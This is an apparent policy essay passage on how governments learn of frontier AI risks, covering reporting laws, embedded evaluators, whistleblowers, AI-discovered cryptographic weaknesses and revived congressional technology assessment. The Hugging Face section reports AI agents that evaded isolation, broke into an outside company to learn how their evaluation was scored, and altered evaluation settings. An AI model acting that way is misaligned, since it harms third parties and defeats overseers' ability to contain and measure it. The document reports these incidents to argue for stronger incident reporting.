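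The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements. It made the first of these with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, also tests unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". He does not name the models or his sources. If he is right, American officials know more about unreleased models than the voluntary agreements suggest, but outsiders cannot tell what the NSA tests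 for or what makes it object.

### What the law requires

The United States briefly had a national reporting rule. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to inform the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They had to report their training plans, how they protected the model, and how it performed in safety tests, including tests of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

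The main American law now in force is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement covers unreleased models more than any other part of the law does, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

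New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Also in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the state requirements may not last.

The European Union's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or after the company learns that it will. Officials therefore learn of a powerful model before anyone knows exactly what it can do. The company must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these reports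 of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

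Few countries have gone as far. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information up to the end of August to assess 24 countries. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. They could not count secret arrangements, such as the one VandeHei describes.

### Assessors inside the companies

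An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

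Evaluators embedded in a company can see how it behaves between releases, which tests of a finished model cannot show. They can also notice when staff disagree with the official account. At Livermore, an assessor whose reports the director could not block might have told Washington about Woodruff's doubts about the X-ray laser years before the auditors did.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners work for the government and have legal authority, while METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation. An evaluator that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism, even if it means to be fair. And this arrangement reveals nothing about a company that declines to host evaluators.

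### Employees who come forward

Employees may be the only source for what a company has decided to hide. California's law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The ban on retaliation covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem may have to rely on general employment law.

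The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission runs a confidential reporting service. These protections are broader, but they mostly help someone who thinks the company has broken a rule, and an employee may be alarmed by something legal.

Whistleblowing is also unpredictable. It depends on an employee noticing a danger, understanding it and risking their career to report it. An official then has to decide whether that one employee is right.

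| Channel | What it can reveal | When | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosure | Almost anything the company knows | At any stage | The company | Whatever the company prefers not to share |
| State testing | Abilities that officials can check for themselves | Usually near release | The state runs the tests; the company usually grants access | Dangers nobody tests for, and models nobody hands over |
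| Reporting laws | Large models, incidents and some risk assessments | From training (EU) to after an incident | Legislators set the terms; the company writes the report | Anything outside the legal definitions |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal practice and disagreements | Throughout development | The company sets the access; evaluators write the findings | Companies that refuse, and matters outside the agreed scope |
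| Whistleblowers | Things the company hides | Whenever someone speaks | The employee | Whatever no employee notices or dares to report |

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In late 2026, AI companies told the US government about something officials needed to know but that no law clearly required the companies to report.

Much of the internet's security relies on calculations that are easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. In elliptic-curve cryptography, for example, a computer starts at a known point on a curve and uses a secret number to calculate another point. Anyone may see both points, but finding the secret number should take too long to be practical. A mathematical shortcut would let an attacker find it sooner. Post-quantum cryptography, which governments were already introducing to defend against future quantum computers, relies on different mathematics.

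According to VandeHei, the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

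AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds a report from The Information that in mid-November OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break cryptography and warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

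On 2 December the White House cyber office, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency publicly announced, in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA*, that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they had reached this view "in consultation with" the companies, so it was not an entirely independent check on what the companies had told them. The NSA also told the owners of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

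People easily confused these discoveries with research that Anthropic had published two days earlier on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic showed the lattice results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing them. Within days of publication, outside experts could say that the work was interesting but did not threaten systems in use. Nobody outside a small circle could judge whether the secret findings did.

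The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and give any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 8 December that the agency disputes these reports. Both news organisations that reported the request relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agency nor the companies have publicly confirmed it.

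In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. They wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention being asked to pause or say that they had paused. They argued that testing models for this ability gives defenders time to prepare, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

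The companies also refused to publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they reported them. If the October date is right and Anthropic told the government soon afterwards, officials knew within weeks.

It also matters whether the two discoveries were independent. If two groups find the same weakness without hearing from each other, that is good evidence that a third group could find it too, perhaps in another country. "Separately found" suggests the discoveries were independent, but "largely reproduced" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI knew roughly what to look for, which can make a discovery much easier.

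The public had to guess at the details. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which sets the civilian standards, published only a short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. Cloudflare, a large internet company, had received a briefing. As Soghoian understands it, the cryptographers who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access if they spoke.

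Soghoian also asks whether the NSA, which exploits weak codes as well as protecting against them, already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, it had a reason to keep quiet. There is no public evidence that it knew, but a company that reports a flaw only to such an agency cannot assume that the agency will want to fix it.

The announcements were confusing enough to rattle investors, and on 5 December an unnamed US official said that "the world is not ending". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's coordinated statements as an attempt to calm people. It also quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who linked the companies' cooperation to their promises in the September accord.

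Voluntary disclosure worked quite well here. The companies apparently told officials before the public or any known attacker found out, and officials used the warning to speed up a change already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

But the companies had good reasons to cooperate. They depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and nobody could blame them for flaws that had always been in the mathematics. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that they would report their own mistakes as quickly.

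### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI made such a mistake in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

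Officials could have read about the incident by August. It is unclear when OpenAI first told any of them, or whether it did so before the public knew. In November, according to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit may force a company to hand over documents, but it is a slow way for a government to find out what happened.

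The reporting laws are unclear about a case like this. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, only when it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Nothing of that size seems to have happened at Hugging Face.

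The remaining category is more likely to apply. It covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents that secretly exchanged messages while supposedly isolated might qualify. But the law excludes deception in an evaluation meant to bring it out, and OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether this was deception. If the incident qualified, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to tell the state.

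The European code of practice fits better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and requires a first report within five days. But it would apply only if the European rules covered the models in the test, and the Commission could not yet enforce those rules in July. New York's law was not in force, and the 2023 federal rule was no longer in effect.

OpenAI also described a separate incident on 19 July, in an account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his newsletter *AI #195* (2026). Five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers and changed the settings of an evaluation. Hugging Face, the victim in the first incident, could have noticed an intruder and called the authorities. The second incident had no outside victim, so officials depended on OpenAI to tell them unless an employee spoke up.

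### Should governments require more reporting?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) makes one of the stronger cases for compulsory reporting. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks governments may eventually need to restrict AI development, but his argument for reporting assumes only that they should keep the option of doing so.

Barnett reasons that governments have to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because such a model is very hard to contain once it exists. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, but a small cluster can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training itself creates many copies, so a company that deleted a dangerous model might still be unable to prove that no copy survived.

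Nobody knows in advance which model will be dangerous, so Barnett wants governments to collect information early. At a minimum, he would protect whistleblowers and require companies to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of AI hardware. He also suggests outside audits, interviews with staff and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Without these measures, he argues, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed.

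The paperwork is probably a modest burden for the largest developers, which already run most of the tests that a government would want to see. Rules that differ between jurisdictions are more of a nuisance. A company facing an incident in 2027 may have 15 days to tell California, 72 hours to tell New York and as little as two days to tell the EU, with different definitions in each. Short deadlines also lead people to report before they know what happened. METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in was useful because someone had time to investigate, so it makes sense to require a brief warning first and a fuller report later.

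Leaks are a bigger worry. VandeHei says intelligence officials feared that China might steal the companies' cryptography research, and every agency that holds a copy gives thieves another target. A state emergency office would be a poor place to keep instructions for breaking encryption. A company can often report what it has found without explaining how, but even that may reveal too much. According to Soghoian, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's new guidance that the secret discovery might be a way to attack a common kind of elliptic curve with ordinary computers. Valsorda may be wrong, but a hostile government could make the same inference.

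Compulsory reporting could also discourage companies from testing for dangers, since a bad result could lead officials to ask them to stop work. A government can reduce this problem by requiring the tests as well as the reports, but it then has to know which tests to require.

Reporting triggers, the conditions fixed in advance that require a developer to inform the government, are hard to write well. Training compute is an attractive trigger because a company can estimate it beforehand and a regulator can check it without a theory of intelligence. But Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. After two years, a model that once needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need about 10<sup>25</sup> at the slowest rate and about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> at the fastest. A dangerous model could then fall far below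 California's threshold and go unreported, while harmless models above it would still trigger reports. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training compute.

The hardest objection, which Barnett concedes, is that tests often fail to capture the abilities that matter and scores are difficult to turn into estimates of risk. An official who learns that a model has gained ten points on a benchmark may be no wiser than Churchill would have been with a table of nuclear measurements. Barnett's answer is to act cautiously without waiting for a clear signal. That is a reason to collect information early, but officials would still not know which report should alarm them.

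These problems affect reports about abilities much more than reports about incidents. A non-specialist can understand a break-in at another company, a rule requiring companies to report one needs no compute threshold, and a company may be reluctant to volunteer the information. The case for compulsory incident reporting is therefore strong, and the Hugging Face break-in suggests that California's definition is too narrow. A law could require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

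A useful trigger for reporting a model's abilities would be a concrete finding instead of a score. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption that much of the world uses. The discovery was not an incident under any of the three laws, although California's periodic summaries might eventually have mentioned it. A duty to report any serious new weakness that a model finds in widely used security systems would have covered it. The report would need to go to someone who could judge it and keep it secret.

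## Who in government could judge what it is told, and act on it?

In 1944, John Anderson asked Churchill for a study of how to prevent a nuclear arms race, and Churchill refused. The British government had the information, but the one man who could act on it did not want anyone to examine it. Reporting rules and model tests could leave a minister responsible for AI in a similar position, with plenty of reports and no way to tell which should worry her.

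Someone has to work out what a finding would change, then tell someone who can act on it. A technology assessment office can do this for a legislature. A government can also set up a temporary commission, a standing council of scientists, two teams that argue opposite sides, or a task force of its own officials. The longest and best-documented experiment is the US Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995.

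### How Congress got its own experts

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees too often relied for expert advice on "the very scientists who have conceived the program", who would also spend the money if Congress approved it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes the speech. Bartlett wanted Congress to have its own scientific advisers. Congress passed the Technology Assessment Act in 1972, partly because members had stopped trusting figures from Presidents Johnson and Nixon.

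The law required the office to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology, including economic, social and political ones. Congress was asking about the significance of technology, which Roosevelt had not asked Bush to study in 1941. Some people doubted that anyone could answer. The management writer Peter Drucker predicted a fiasco because he thought nobody could know the long-term effects of a new technology.

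A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office, and its chairmanship alternated between the chambers. Most studies began with a request from the chairman of a congressional committee. According to *Science and Congress* (Keiper 2005), the office also required the agreement of the committee's senior minority member, and the board had to approve the study before work began.

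These rules made it hard for one party to use the office against the other. They also made it unlikely that the office would study a subject that interested no senior member of Congress. The director could start a study after consulting the board, and staff sometimes suggested ideas informally to congressional aides, but the office usually worked on what politicians asked for.

The office had 140 to 200 staff and consulted perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. In its mature years it published 20 to 30 reports annually, at roughly half a million dollars each. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Keiper reports that new staff trained only in science often left within months because they found policy work too ambiguous, and that people trained only in policy also fit in poorly. Those who stayed often had training in more than one field. One had degrees in religious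 studies and forestry, and another was a nurse with a doctorate in philosophy. They resembled the generally educated scientists Scott Buchanan thought were missing from public decisions.

The reports offered options instead of recommendations. In 1983, a committee asked about the polygraph, or lie detector. The staff reviewed the published research and found no scientific basis for using the machine to screen employees. Congress relied partly on this report when it restricted such tests by law in 1988. A 1994 study of the Social Security Administration's new computers helped Congress save several hundred million dollars, more than ten times the office's annual budget.

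The 1972 law required executive departments to give the office information, and the board could issue subpoenas, though it apparently never did. But the law also barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities. The office didn't need them to assess the polygraph, because other people had done the experiments, but an office that could not test an AI model would depend on results from the company or from another agency.

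### The charges of slowness and bias

A full assessment could take 18 months or more. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said in 2001 that too many reports arrived well after Congress had made its decision. An 18-month study of AI hacking that began in June 2025 would have come out in December 2026. During the study's first ten months, no model could have beaten even the UK AI Security Institute's small practice network. By publication, two models had taken over the institute's hardest network.

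The office could not easily please its critics by working faster. In its early years, some complained that it produced too many short analyses and neglected the long term, while later critics said it concentrated on long studies and neglected what committees needed.

The most damaging accusation of bias against the Office of Technology Assessment came in 1977. Board members had been placing their own aides on the staff, and the first director, Emilio Daddario, resigned abruptly that May. A Republican then left the board, saying that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to control the office, and Daddario denied being forced out.

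The next director, Russell Peterson, took hiring away from the board. When a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson replied that he would rather have "half the budget and a credible organization". He resigned less than a year and a half into the job, after Senator Orrin Hatch, who objected to a proposed study of population growth and contraception, accused him of waste and ethical lapses.

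His successor, Jack Gibbons, avoided firm positions on policy. Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) cites a 1991 study by two research institutes, one conservative and one centrist, which found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible. Some conservatives disagreed, largely because of its studies of missile defence. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, later answered that the technology clearly would not work as its supporters claimed, and that the office had said so. An agency that reaches a clear conclusion about a president's favourite project will probably look partisan to his supporters, even if it is right.

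A report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, argued instead that analysts make value judgements whenever they decide what to study, so claims of objectivity can mislead. It also found that the office did not consistently identify ethical and social consequences, particularly those that arise when several technologies interact. If this is fair, the office shared some of the earlier nuclear reviews' difficulty with consequences, even though a law required it to consider them.

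### Closure and the attempts to revive it

Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994 and wanted to cut its budget. Representative Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill, praised the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment but said other agencies did the same work. A proposal to move a smaller version of the office into the Congressional Research Service failed, and it closed at the end of September 1995. Leary's *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (1995) reported that the office was still widely praised for its impartial advice. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that closing it would save $22 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs.

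The political scientist Bruce Bimber, quoted in Cato Unbound, noted that the office had a less formal role in making policy than its sister agencies. No stage of legislation required one of its reports. Both parties respected it for its neutrality, but Congress could pass a budget or a defence bill without it.

It is hard to say how much Congress lost when the office closed. In 2001 the House voted 265 to 162 on human cloning. Agres, in The Scientist, quotes Representative Peter Deutsch as saying his colleagues were "the least informed collectively" that they had been on any issue in his nine years there. His remark shows a need for advice, but members had also voted in ignorance while the office existed.

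The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gradually took over some of the work. It published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than the old office produced in a typical year. In 2019 it set up a larger science unit with 49 staff and plans for up to 140. In a review that year, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a science adviser for Congress. The Academy did not consider reviving the old office, because Congress had declined to do so for more than two decades. It also found that no agency was clearly responsible for identifying technologies that might matter later.

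Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final act did not include the money.

The campaign resumed in the autumn of 2026 because of AI. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wrote that six of the largest technology companies together employed two lobbyists for every three members of Congress. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, also called for a revival. On 29 October, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. In the sponsors' announcement, Sean Casten says he can evaluate energy technologies himself but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition to Create*, 2026).

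The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry for up to a year. It would also carry out longer studies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

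The two-week limit addresses the old complaint about slowness, and an office that did both kinds of work would suit AI better than the original did. Short postings would bring in people with recent knowledge, but someone on leave from an AI company may hesitate to criticise it before going back. Funding is a bigger problem, because the bill specifies none and the most recent request, $6 million, is less than a fifth of the old office's 1995 budget after inflation. Congress also had only about two months left to pass the bill when the sponsors introduced it. If it fails, they will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

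Congress seems to need the help. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies were offering members draft bills. One bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An adviser who did not work for the industry could have told members that the break-in at Hugging Face would probably have fallen far below that threshold.

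### A temporary commission or a standing council

Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department adviser, wants Congress to set up a bipartisan commission on AI risk. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes that it be made up of congressional committee leaders, former officials, independent experts, and representatives of the public and of business, including AI developers. The commission would have six months to produce a first report.

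Baird would ask the commission what role the federal government should have and which abilities it needs to build, including any emergency measures. The commission would also define the responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI and how to enforce them. It would decide how companies, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks, and consider which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent. Baird would require embedded reviewers and government safety reviews without waiting for the commission.

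Six months is short enough to be useful, and these questions are about consequences and powers as well as technology. Baird's precedents are less reassuring than she suggests. After the Cold War, a commission proposed that American intelligence agencies pay more attention to threats such as international terrorism, by her account years before most Americans understood the danger. But the far-reaching reforms she describes came only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The later example is partly her own work, since she ran the foundation whose task force produced a plan for sharing intelligence in 2002. Agencies began to adopt that plan quickly, but by then everyone agreed that something had gone badly wrong.

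A commission also disbands when it finishes. A report published in spring 2027 would describe the models available then, and no member would be responsible for checking whether later models were different.

A standing council avoids this problem because its members can compare one year with the next, and they already have security clearances when something urgent happens. American presidents have had scientific councils of various kinds on and off since 1951. The Atomic Energy Commission also had a standing council, the General Advisory Committee. In 1949 the committee saw the dangers of the hydrogen bomb but missed the flaw in the design, and Strauss could fairly object that its members were giving advice about diplomacy.

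A council on AI made up only of computer scientists would invite the same objection. They could say whether a model can find weaknesses in a bank's software, but a central banker would know better what would happen if customers panicked. The council would need people with that kind of knowledge as full members, and its remit would have to cover the consequences of AI. Its influence would still depend on the president's willingness to listen.

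### Two teams on opposite sides

A leader who cannot judge an argument directly may learn more from hearing two teams criticize each other's arguments. Both teams see the same evidence, but one argues that a discovery is real and important and the other argues that it is not. The leader can then apply Goldman's test of how well each expert answers the other. The Cambridge citizens' board did something similar when it held a mock trial, as did the British Cabinet in 1942 when it asked a judge to weigh the arguments about bombing.

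The method would have been most useful to Churchill in 1941. If he had given Blackett half an hour to argue against Cherwell's hope of building the bomb in Britain alone, Churchill might have answered Roosevelt's offer of a joint project sooner.

How much officials can learn from rival teams depends largely on who picks them. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet military aims. It deliberately chose people who already took a darker view of those aims than its own analysts did. Their report could show officials what the pessimists thought, but their agreement was no evidence that they were right.

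Assigning a team to argue the opposing case can also make a settled question look open. If nearly every competent cryptographer thinks an attack works, a team ordered to deny it may mislead a minister who judges arguments by how fluently they are presented. A test is usually better than a debate for checking claims about what a model can do. Opposed teams are more useful for questions that no test can answer, such as whether other countries would treat an American lead in AI as a threat.

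### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced a federal AI task force, which he called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The article also names three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) instead describes Clayton and Ferguson as joint heads. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff.

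Trump said the task force would coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It is meant to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Little is publicly known about what it has done since. Clayton commented on the secret cryptography findings in December, but that does not show whether the task force had any part in handling them.

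Its great advantage over a commission or a congressional office is that its members can act. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and can take a finding to the president the same day. Michael and Kupor could help the government change what it buys and whom it hires.

It is much less clear that the task force can judge what companies tell it. None of the four named members comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, and the announced list of people to consult leaves out independent scientists. The members may have good technical staff, but the group may still be slow to recognise a discovery that is a reason to stop, because Trump put leading the world first among its aims.

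### Why most alarms would be false

If important discoveries were rare, most of the claims that even a very good panel passed would be false. Suppose officials hear 200 claims of important discoveries in a year, and only 2 are true. The panel passes 90 per cent of true claims but also 10 per cent of false ones. On average it passes 1.8 true claims and 19.8 false ones, so only about 8 per cent of the claims it passes are true.

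Suppose a second panel, equally good and independent of the first, examines the claims that the first one passed. It passes 90 per cent of the 1.8 true claims, or 1.62, and 10 per cent of the 19.8 false ones, or 1.98. About 45 per cent of the remaining claims are true. But a true claim now has to get past both panels, so the chance of missing it rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent.

Most of the gain disappears if both panels rely on the same researchers. Any false claim that reaches the second panel has already fooled the first, perhaps because of an error in the researchers' data. If the second panel uses the same data, it is likely to make the same mistake. In the table, the second panel repeats the first panel's verdict in some share of cases and judges independently in the rest. Each panel, taken alone, is as accurate as before.

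| Share of cases in which the second panel repeats the first | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.98 | 45% |
| One in ten | 1.64 | 3.76 | 30% |
| Half | 1.71 | 10.89 | 14% |
| All | 1.80 | 19.80 | 8% |

If one panel copies a tenth of its verdicts from another, the two together pass almost twice as many false claims as two independent panels would. Los Alamos found Livermore's mistake about the X-ray laser by examining how Livermore had made its measurements. A reviewer who accepted the readings would have confirmed the mistake. For AI, a second panel should therefore run its own tests, or at least choose them, instead of rereading the company's report.

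An 8 per cent success rate may still be good enough to justify a cheap next step. The first panel in the example raises about 22 alarms, roughly as many as the reports the Office of Technology Assessment published in a year. Full studies of all of them, at half a million dollars each, would cost about $11 million, or half the office's final budget. That is a small price for finding two discoveries as important as fission. But starting a crash programme or banning a line of research because of a single alarm would be absurd.

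Nobody knows the real numbers, and the results depend heavily on them. If 20 of the 200 claims were true, the first panel alone would be right half the time. Officials who learned to judge bold claims about AI when most were wrong may therefore dismiss too many now that more are coming true.

### Would any of these bodies have helped before?

Leaders had versions of several of these bodies when they made the earlier decisions. Roosevelt's policy group was an executive task force but hardly discussed policy. Stimson's Interim Committee was a temporary commission that began work less than three months before Hiroshima. Truman had a standing council in 1949, and Congress already had its technology office when Reagan announced his missile defence. Each body started late, answered a narrower question or reported to someone who had already made up his mind.

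An office serving the legislature would have had no part in the decisions of 1941 and 1945, because the bomb was kept secret from most of Congress. It could have done more in 1950, when a few analysts working for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy might have asked who had checked Teller's calculations.

None of these bodies could have forced a leader to follow its advice, and in a democracy none should have that power. But a law could require a leader to answer serious warnings in writing by a fixed date, and to show the answer to a few legislators with security clearance. Such a law would have made it harder for Churchill to dismiss Anderson with a question in the margin, though he could still have given a bad answer.

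The table's entries are judgements about what might have happened, not findings. They cover the decisions to pursue the atomic bomb (1941), use it (1945) and develop the hydrogen bomb (1950), and Reagan's promise of a missile defence (1983).

| Body | 1941 | 1945 | 1950 | 1983 | Was or would anyone be obliged to act on its advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment office | Unlikely: Congress was not told | Unlikely, for the same reason | Probably, by questioning Teller's figures | A little: it existed, but reported after the speech | No |
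| Temporary commission | Yes on feasibility, as the MAUD Committee did | Probably, if it had started in 1944 | Probably, given six months to check the design | Possibly, if it had reported before the speech | No |
| Standing scientific council | A little: Hankey's panel reported after Churchill decided | A little, unless its remit included politics | Partly: it saw the consequences but missed the flaw | A little: Reagan did not wait for advice | No |
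| Two opposed teams | Yes, on whether Britain could go it alone | Probably, on how long an American monopoly would last | Probably, if one team had to attack the design | Possibly, if they had their own data | No, though the leader would have to hear both sides |
| Executive task force | A little: Roosevelt's group barely discussed policy | Probably, if Churchill had accepted Anderson's proposal | A little: Truman's committee of three met only twice | Unlikely: few officials knew the speech was coming | No, but its members could act within their own departments |
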